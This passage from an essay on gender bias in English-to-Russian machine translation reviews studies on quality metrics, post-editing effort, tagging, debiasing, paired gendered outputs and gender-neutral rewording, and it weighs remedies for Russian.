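Russian grammar could be part of the reason for the preference. In the Spanish "la profesora", the words agree in gender. Профессор прочитала combines a masculine noun with a feminine verb, and although this is standard Russian, Slioussar and Antropova's participants rated sentences of this kind lower than all-masculine ones. A metric trained on human ratings may also score them lower. The smaller differences in Ukrainian, where професорка agrees with its verb, fit this explanation. Even so, such a metric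 would penalise one of the main ways to show in Russian that a professor is a woman.

The choice of noun may also affect the scores. The instructions asked Claude for the "female" form of each job title, but Filandrianos and colleagues do not report how often the Russian versions kept the masculine noun. If some versions use titles like авторка (avtorka, "woman author"), a lower score may partly reflect the title's contested tone. Comparing jobs that have an ordinary feminine noun with jobs that don't would help separate this effect from other causes, and the dataset already records the occupation in each text.

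The selection of texts also limits what the averages show about everyday Russian. The researchers dropped a text from every language if its masculine and feminine versions were identical in any one of them, which removed 1,034 of 9,805 texts. In Russian, the two versions would be identical for a sentence like врач работает (vrach rabotayet, "the doctor works"). Because every remaining text shows gender, a metric's preference would affect ordinary Russian text less often than it affects this test.

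### Counting the people in a translated story

A translation can also get a high quality score even if a character's gender changes partway through. Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) had four language models translate 360 very short English stories into Russian, Arabic and Romanian for *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*. In one story, an architect thinks that "her day was going well" and is then happy to discuss "her career trajectory". Native speakers counted the people in each translation, and the right answer was always one. The researchers chose this task partly because of news reports about asylum applications that failed after a translation turned "I" into "we", as if more than one person were applying.

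| Model | Quality score in Russian | Correct counts in Russian |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 22B | 83.7 | 80.6% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 83.4 | 80.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.2 | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.5 | 84.7% |

EuroLLM and Aya Expanse are statistically tied for the highest CometKiwi 22 quality score, slightly ahead of Gemma. But readers miscounted or could not count the people in about 70 of EuroLLM's translations, compared with only 41 of Gemma's. Llama had the lowest quality score, but readers had this problem with fewer of its translations than EuroLLM's.

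When readers counted more than one person, the usual cause was a pronoun of the wrong gender or a noun that alternated between masculine and feminine forms. Counting measures consistency, however, and a consistent translation can still have the wrong gender. The architect's story could begin in several ways:

| Russian wording | Likely count | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| архитектор думала, что её день (arkhitektor dumala, chto yeyo den') | One | Correct |
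| архитектор думал, что его день (arkhitektor dumal, chto yego den') | One | Wrong |
| архитектор думал, что её день (arkhitektor dumal, chto yeyo den') | Probably two | Inconsistent |

A system that made every character a man would score 100%, while one that got the pronoun right but used a masculine verb would lose marks. The published results do not separate stories with "she" from stories with "he", so Gemma may have been better at using the pronouns or more consistent in choosing the masculine.

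It is also unclear how the Russian readers treated архитектор думала, which has a masculine noun and a feminine verb. They were supposed to answer "None" if a text was ungrammatical or unclear, but the instructions did not mention this combination. Mohammed and colleagues describe the "None" cases as having both a noun-verb mismatch and inconsistent pronouns, and acknowledge that conventions about masculine job titles may have influenced the readers. The readers probably accepted the combination in most cases. If about half the stories have "she" and readers had rejected the combination every time, a system could have reached 80% only by turning many of the women into men or finding feminine nouns for them.

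### The cost of correcting the output

Quality scores are also a poor guide to how much work gender errors cause. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) asked 88 people to correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish and German. Each set had 250 sentences. Two different people edited each sentence, one to describe a woman and the other to describe a man.

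| Editors and text | Time for feminine versions | Time for masculine versions |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, Italian, source shows gender | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min |
| Professionals, Italian, ambiguous "I" | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min |
| Professionals, Italian, other ambiguous sentences | 2 h 38 min | 57 min |
| Professionals, Spanish, ambiguous sentences | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min |
| Professionals, German, ambiguous sentences | 2 h 12 min | 30 min |
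| School students, Italian, ambiguous sentences | 2 h 8 min | 29 min |

On average, the feminine versions took about twice as long to edit. They needed about three times as many edits based on the figures in the results, although the paper's summary gives four times. The gap was smallest when the English showed the person's gender, because the system then got more of the feminine forms right. All the sentences required a choice of gender, so the difference would be smaller in text that mentions people less often.

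The researchers applied common rates to the professionals' Italian texts. If the price depended on the amount of editing, the feminine versions would cost €202.63 and the masculine ones €177.30. If it depended only on the length of the source, both would cost €177.30, and the translator would not be paid for the extra editing in the feminine versions.

Savoldi and colleagues also checked whether an automatic measure of bias could predict the extra effort. Sentence by sentence, the difference in BLEU between the two genders correlated only weakly with the differences in editing time (−0.18) and number of edits (−0.19). BLEU needs a human translation, so the result doesn't directly apply to quality estimation metrics, but it gives reason not to assume that a small difference in score means little extra work for the user.

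These times are for Google Translate in 2024, and Russian could take more or less time to edit. In a text about a woman doctor, an editor could leave врач (vrach, "doctor") unchanged and correct only the verbs, adjectives and pronouns. A female customer's account of a purchase might take more work than in Italian, where "ho comprato" ("I bought") is the same for men and women. In Russian, the editor would have to change купил (kupil) to купила (kupila) and make the same change to almost every other past-tense verb about the customer.

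## What can change the outcome

A developer can prevent some of this editing by telling the system the person's gender, retraining the model, showing the user both the masculine and feminine versions, or having the system phrase the Russian without showing gender. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on other languages. Some are easier in Russian because a masculine noun like врач (vrach, "doctor") often needs no correction, but others are harder because so many verbs show gender.

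### Supplying the gender

The simplest way to supply a gender is to add a tag, a word such as "female", in front of the source sentence. Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models*, compared tagging with having a language model correct the finished translation. They tested the translation models OPUS-MT and mBART on 810 short English sentences, made by putting 81 occupations into ten templates. Two templates were about Anne ("Anne is a doctor"), two were about Tom, and six gave no gender. Two Ukrainian speakers labelled the gender of every translation.

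For the tagging, a script put "female", "male" or "neutral" in front of 1,287 English sentences, based on words such as "mother" and "he". The researchers then trained both models further on these sentences and their Ukrainian translations. For the correction, they gave the original models' output to Lapa, a Ukrainian language model, and told it to put the occupation in the right gender without changing the sentence's structure.

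| Correct gender in Ukrainian | OPUS-MT, all sentences | OPUS-MT, Anne | mBART, all sentences | mBART, Anne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 76.4% | 25.3% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| Tags | 77.6% | 12.3% | 77.5% | 4.3% |
| Correction by Lapa | 84.6% | 68.5% | 86.9% | 76.5% |

The scores for all sentences are misleading because they count the masculine as correct when the English gives no gender. A system that always used the masculine would score 80%, since it would be right in eight of the ten templates. With tags, mBART came close to doing this, using the feminine in only 7 of the 162 sentences about Anne and in none of the 81 that called her "experienced".

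Ivanovs and colleagues suggest that the tags conflicted with what the models had already learned, and that 1,287 sentences were too few to change it. The script may also have contributed. If it recognised pronouns and words like "mother" but not names, it would have tagged training sentences about someone named Anna as neutral.

Correction worked much better, though it was least reliable for women in jobs associated with men, where mBART's accuracy reached only 62.9%. Sometimes Lapa made the adjective feminine and left the noun masculine. The researchers also supplied the right gender each time, which wouldn't happen in ordinary use. A working service would first have to find the gender cue in the source, which translation systems often fail to do, and then run a second model on every sentence.

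Much of the Ukrainian gain would not carry over to Russian. Lapa's typical correction was to replace the masculine noun in Анна – лікар (Anna – likar, "Anna is a doctor") with a feminine one, giving Анна – лікарка (Anna – likarka). The Russian equivalent, Анна — врач, is already correct. The same instruction in Russian could produce the rude врачиха (vrachikha) or a contested title such as авторка (avtorka, "woman author"). A better instruction would be to keep the masculine noun unless its feminine form is in ordinary use, and to make the past-tense verbs and pronouns feminine.

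Tagging for Russian would need different training sentences too. In Она врач (ona vrach, "she is a doctor"), the noun is the same as it would be for a man, so a model would learn little from it about what the tag should change. It would learn more from sentences with past-tense verbs.

Tags can work in Russian. In *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024) put a masculine or feminine tag directly after each ambiguous word and trained a model on sentences drawn from about 50,000 pairs per language. The model then rewrote existing translations, choosing only among versions that differed in gendered forms. About 87% of the masculine and feminine word pairs it produced in Russian matched those of human annotators. This may have worked when the Ukrainian tags didn't because rewriting a good translation is easier than producing one, the training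 set was larger, and the tags were placed differently.

### Changing the model

*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (Iluz and colleagues) compares hard debiasing on OPUS-MT with two other methods, INLP and LEACE. INLP learns the gender direction from data instead of from word pairs. LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents any linear classifier (a simple program that sorts items into categories) from detecting gender.

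The gain of only 0.2 points in Russian is hard to interpret because two sets of results conflict. In the results by language, which include this gain, the best scores for German, Hebrew and Russian average 50.5%. But in the results by method, LEACE alone averages 53.8% across the same three languages, higher than the supposed best. One set must be wrong or describe something else, so Russian may have gained more than 0.2 points.

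The researchers also checked one hard-debiasing setup by hand. It changed 184 of 1,584 translations, and about 59 of those changes (32%) corrected the gender. Hard debiasing and LEACE did little harm to general translation quality, but INLP lowered it noticeably.

Even perfect debiasing would leave much of the problem unsolved. A model that no longer associates mechanics with men can still default to the masculine for everyone, and it still has to use "she" in the source to choose the right gender. This fits the sampled Russian translations, in which hard debiasing produced no feminine forms for the woman mechanic.

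Balanced fine-tuning gives the model examples to follow instead of removing information. Ivanovs and colleagues recount that in 2020 Saunders and Byrne further trained an existing translation model on a small, hand-written set of sentences about occupations, with equal numbers of men and women. Because such training can make a model forget other things it has learned, they used two safeguards. One limits changes to the model's most important parameters, and the other lets the retrained model change only the gendered forms in the original translation. General quality, as measured by BLEU, did not fall.

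For Russian, the choice of examples would matter more than their number. Pairs such as врач пришёл (vrach prishyol, "the doctor came") and врач пришла (vrach prishla) would train the model to make the verb agree with the doctor's gender. The set would also need English sentences with "he" and "she", so that the model learned to match the verb ending to the pronoun. Without such a cue, even a model with no bias toward either gender would have to choose one form, and it would be wrong for about half the people in a mixed population.

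### Offering both versions

A system that shows both a masculine and a feminine translation does not have to guess the person's gender. When Google introduced this feature in 2018, it covered single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and sentences translated from Turkish into English. Johnson describes its later extension to English-to-Spanish sentences. According to Google's help page *Get gendered translations*, users can get both versions of single words in several languages and of short sentences in fewer. Russian was not among the first languages, and it is unclear whether Google or its competitors now offer both versions of Russian sentences. Offering both versions of single words would help little, because Russian often shows the person's gender in the verb.

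Two complete versions are not enough for a sentence with two people of unknown gender. "The doctor thanked the teacher" has four possible translations, and a sentence with *n* such people has 2ⁿ. Garg and colleagues avoid writing them all out by training the model to produce one translation with a choice at each point where gender matters:

врач {поблагодарил / поблагодарила} {учителя / учительницу}

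(vrach poblagodaril / poblagodarila uchitelya / uchitel'nitsu)

The model also records which English word each choice belongs to. Here the first choice belongs to "doctor" and the second to "teacher", so a user who picks a woman doctor gets поблагодарила whatever the teacher's gender. If "doctor" also had an adjective, the same choice would change the adjective's gender too. The method adds no separate component, so it takes little more computation than ordinary translation.

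Russian had the weakest results of the six languages tested.

| Measure | Russian | Other five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences needing alternatives that got them | 77.2% | 86.7–94.4% |
| Sentences given alternatives that needed them | 80.7% | 86.7–94.3% |
| Human annotators' word pairs that the system reproduced | 39.8% | 50.9–67.3% |
| Choices linked to the right person | 91.0% | 92.5–94.6% |
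| Change in general quality (BLEU) | −0.7 | −0.5 to 0 |

The third figure looks worse than it is, because a system that picks a different verb from the annotators can still offer a correct pair. The first figure is more serious because, in nearly a quarter of the Russian sentences that called for a choice, the user would see one gender and no sign that another was possible.

A user can ask a general language model for alternatives. Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, tested GPT-4o on 30 ambiguous English sentences. By default, about three quarters of its translations into Greek, German and Spanish were masculine. When asked for "all the possible alternatives in terms of gender", it gave masculine and feminine versions about equally often in all three languages, with an average of 2.4 versions per sentence in Greek and 3.8 in German. EuroLLM 9B, a much smaller model,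 mostly failed to translate the sentences when given the same request, though its responses praised the user's awareness of gender.

That test did not include Russian. Garg and colleagues did test GPT-3.5 on Russian, and it found only 58.2% of the sentences that needed alternatives, compared with at least 83.5% in the other languages they tested it on. Current models are far stronger, but nobody appears to have repeated the Russian test with them.

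### Wording that avoids gender

Russian has several ways to leave the speaker's gender unspecified. "I was disappointed" can become меня разочаровало (menya razocharovalo, "it disappointed me"), and "I would recommend" can become the present-tense рекомендую (rekomenduyu, "I recommend"). A writer can also give both endings, as in купил(а) (kupil(a), "bought"), or put an underscore, called a gender gap, before the feminine ending, as in студент_ка (student_ka, "student").

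In *Did I (she) or I (he) buy this?*, Popović, Lapshinova-Koltunski and Göldner (2025) tested whether language models use gender-neutral wording when asked. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large translated 196 product reviews into Russian and Croatian, first with a plain request and then with a request for a "gender neutral form for the first person". Native-speaker linguists labelled the translations.

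The second request increased the number of double forms like купил(а) but hardly changed the number of reviews that showed no gender. Over 95% of those reviews had no word that needed gender, so the models almost never succeeded in rewriting a sentence to avoid it. GPT-4o mini changed the most, and a large share of its Russian double forms were correct, but about a fifth of its reviews still used a single gender, usually the masculine.

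The models also made mistakes that no Russian speaker would make. One wrote купил(и) (kupil(i)), which combines the masculine with the plural. Another used the neuter купило (kupilo) for the customer. In a parent's review, a model gave the verb about the child both masculine and feminine endings, right after using "he" for the child. Another review began with both Russian words for "unmarried", one for men and one for women, but continued with the masculine я купил (ya kupil, "I bought").

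Popović and colleagues recommend showing the model examples of the desired forms and telling it not to use the neuter, the plural or other tenses. Banning other tenses would prevent some errors but also rule out рекомендую, one of their examples of a good solution.

Models have the same difficulty in other languages. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) used the mGeNTE test to check whether five open models from 2024 could translate neutrally into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Each model first had to label the English sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly. The instructions ruled out double forms, so the model had to reword the sentence, for example by replacing "pensioners" with "people in retirement".

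The models labelled the sentences well, with average scores between 0.88 and 0.94 out of 1. But they often used gendered words to translate sentences they had labelled neutral. In Qwen 2.5 72B, the best of the five, the label "neutral" had about the same influence on neutral translations as on wrongly gendered ones. Clear guidelines in the prompt helped, especially with the larger models.

Rewording is also hard to teach because it has no single right answer. When three professional translators neutralised the same sentences for mGeNTE, all three gave the same wording for only 9% to 15% of them, depending on the language.

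Unless asked to, translation systems rarely switch to neutral wording when a person's gender is unknown. *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) compared sentences in which the gender of "I" or "you" was known with versions in which it was not. Across 21 systems translating into Czech, Icelandic and Spanish, the share of neutral translations never differed by more than three percentage points between the two. Singular "they" had an effect in only five cases. Three were systems translating into Czech, which used neutral wording 7 to 8 points more often, mainly by choosing adjectives with the same form for men and women. This would rarely work in Russian, even though the two languages are related, because nearly all Russian adjectives change with gender in the singular.

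### One sentence in several versions

The ordinary masculine translation of "I bought this and was pleased with it" is Я купил это и остался доволен (ya kupil eto i ostalsya dovolen), in which three words mark the speaker's gender.

| Version | Fidelity | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Double forms: Я купил(а) это и остался/осталась доволен/довольна (ostalsya/ostalas' dovolen/dovol'na) | Keeps the whole meaning but allows only two genders | Acceptable on a form, clumsy in a review |
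| Gender gap: Я купил_а это… (ya kupil_a eto) | Keeps the whole meaning and is meant to include other genders | Unusual, and noticeable as a political choice |
| Rewrite: Покупка меня порадовала (pokupka menya poradovala, "the purchase pleased me") | Keeps the pleasure but only implies who did the buying | Ordinary Russian |

The brackets in купил(а) work because the feminine only adds a letter. Остался and доволен change in other ways, so the writer has to give both forms in full, and there is no obvious way to write them with a gender gap. Neither paired forms nor the gender gap is easy to read aloud, so neither suits dubbing or a voice assistant.

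The rewrite is the best of the three here. Порадовала agrees with покупка ("purchase"), so it doesn't indicate the buyer's gender. Rewriting works less well for "I bought this, took it back and bought another", which is mainly about what the speaker did. Removing the person from each action would make the translation stiff and impersonal.

### Singular "they"

English "they" can refer to one person whose gender is unknown or to a non-binary person, while Russian *oni* ("they") normally refers to several people. In *A gendersemlegesség orosz nyelvi kifejeződése fordítói szemmel* (Hungarian for "The expression of gender neutrality in Russian through translators' eyes"), Balazsin (2024) asked 100 Russian-speaking translators and interpreters how they would handle this difference. The 86 who worked mainly from English translated "They went to the store" four times, first without a picture and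 then once with each of three photographs.

Without a picture, 82 translators used the plural, as expected, because the sentence would normally be about a group. With a computer-generated photo of a feminine-looking man, 46 wrote он (on, "he") and 27 kept the plural. With one of a masculine-looking woman, 45 wrote она (ona, "she") and 27 kept the plural. With a photo of Rain Dove, a model who identifies as non-binary, 39 used the masculine, 30 the plural and two the feminine. The other 15 mostly wrote "he/she", "someone" or человек (chelovek, "person"), or used the neuter.

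Most of the translators therefore went by a person's appearance rather than the pronoun in the source. When asked whether they would support gender-neutral pronouns or language in Russian, 43% of all respondents said no, 35% were undecided and 22% said yes. They were volunteers from Facebook and VKontakte groups, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the profession.

Machine translation does no better in related tests. When Hackenbuchner and colleagues added "their" to test sentences, as in "The assistant finished their work", neutral translations remained at or near zero in Greek, German and Spanish. Some German translations made a single firefighter plural. In Russian, "their" would become свою (svoyu), which does not show the assistant's gender, and the verb would still have to be masculine or feminine.

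### Choosing a remedy

If the source shows that the person is a woman, the system should use that information, because double forms and neutral rewrites would discard something the author said. The most suitable remedy is a correction step that makes verbs and pronouns feminine but usually leaves a noun like врач unchanged. Supporters of feminine titles can object that this hides women wherever the noun is not the subject, and a client who prefers авторка should be able to ask for it. But as a default, feminine agreement avoids imposing a disputed title on a woman who may not want it. For "I", users could set their gender once, and the system could then use feminine forms such as купила (kupila) throughout for a woman. The setting would have to be easy to turn off, because people also translate texts that others have written.

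When the gender is unknown, showing both versions is the most honest solution if someone can choose between them. Each version needs a label in the user's language because many users can't read Russian, and even with labels, some won't know the person's gender. Subtitles and printed signs have room for only one version, so the best option is a short wording that avoids gender and keeps the meaning. If there isn't one, the masculine is easier to defend in врач пришёл ("the doctor came"), where it is the convention, than in я купил ("I bought"), although many readers will probably picture a man in both.

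Both the masculine and the feminine may be wrong for a non-binary person. The translation should follow the person's own usage in Russian, which the English "they" does not reveal, since someone who uses "they" in English may use the masculine, the feminine or the plural in Russian. The neuter is a poor guess, because Popović and colleagues warn that it sounds awkward and may offend when it refers to a person. Rewording the sentence to avoid gender prevents misgendering, but it can also hide that the person is non-binary, which the source may state openly. Savoldi and colleagues make a similar distinction between neutral wording, which includes everyone, and new forms that make non-binary people visible. The plural они keeps the person's identity visible but may seem to refer to a group. One of Balazsin's respondents would add a footnote the first time it appears, which could work in a novel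 but not in a text message.
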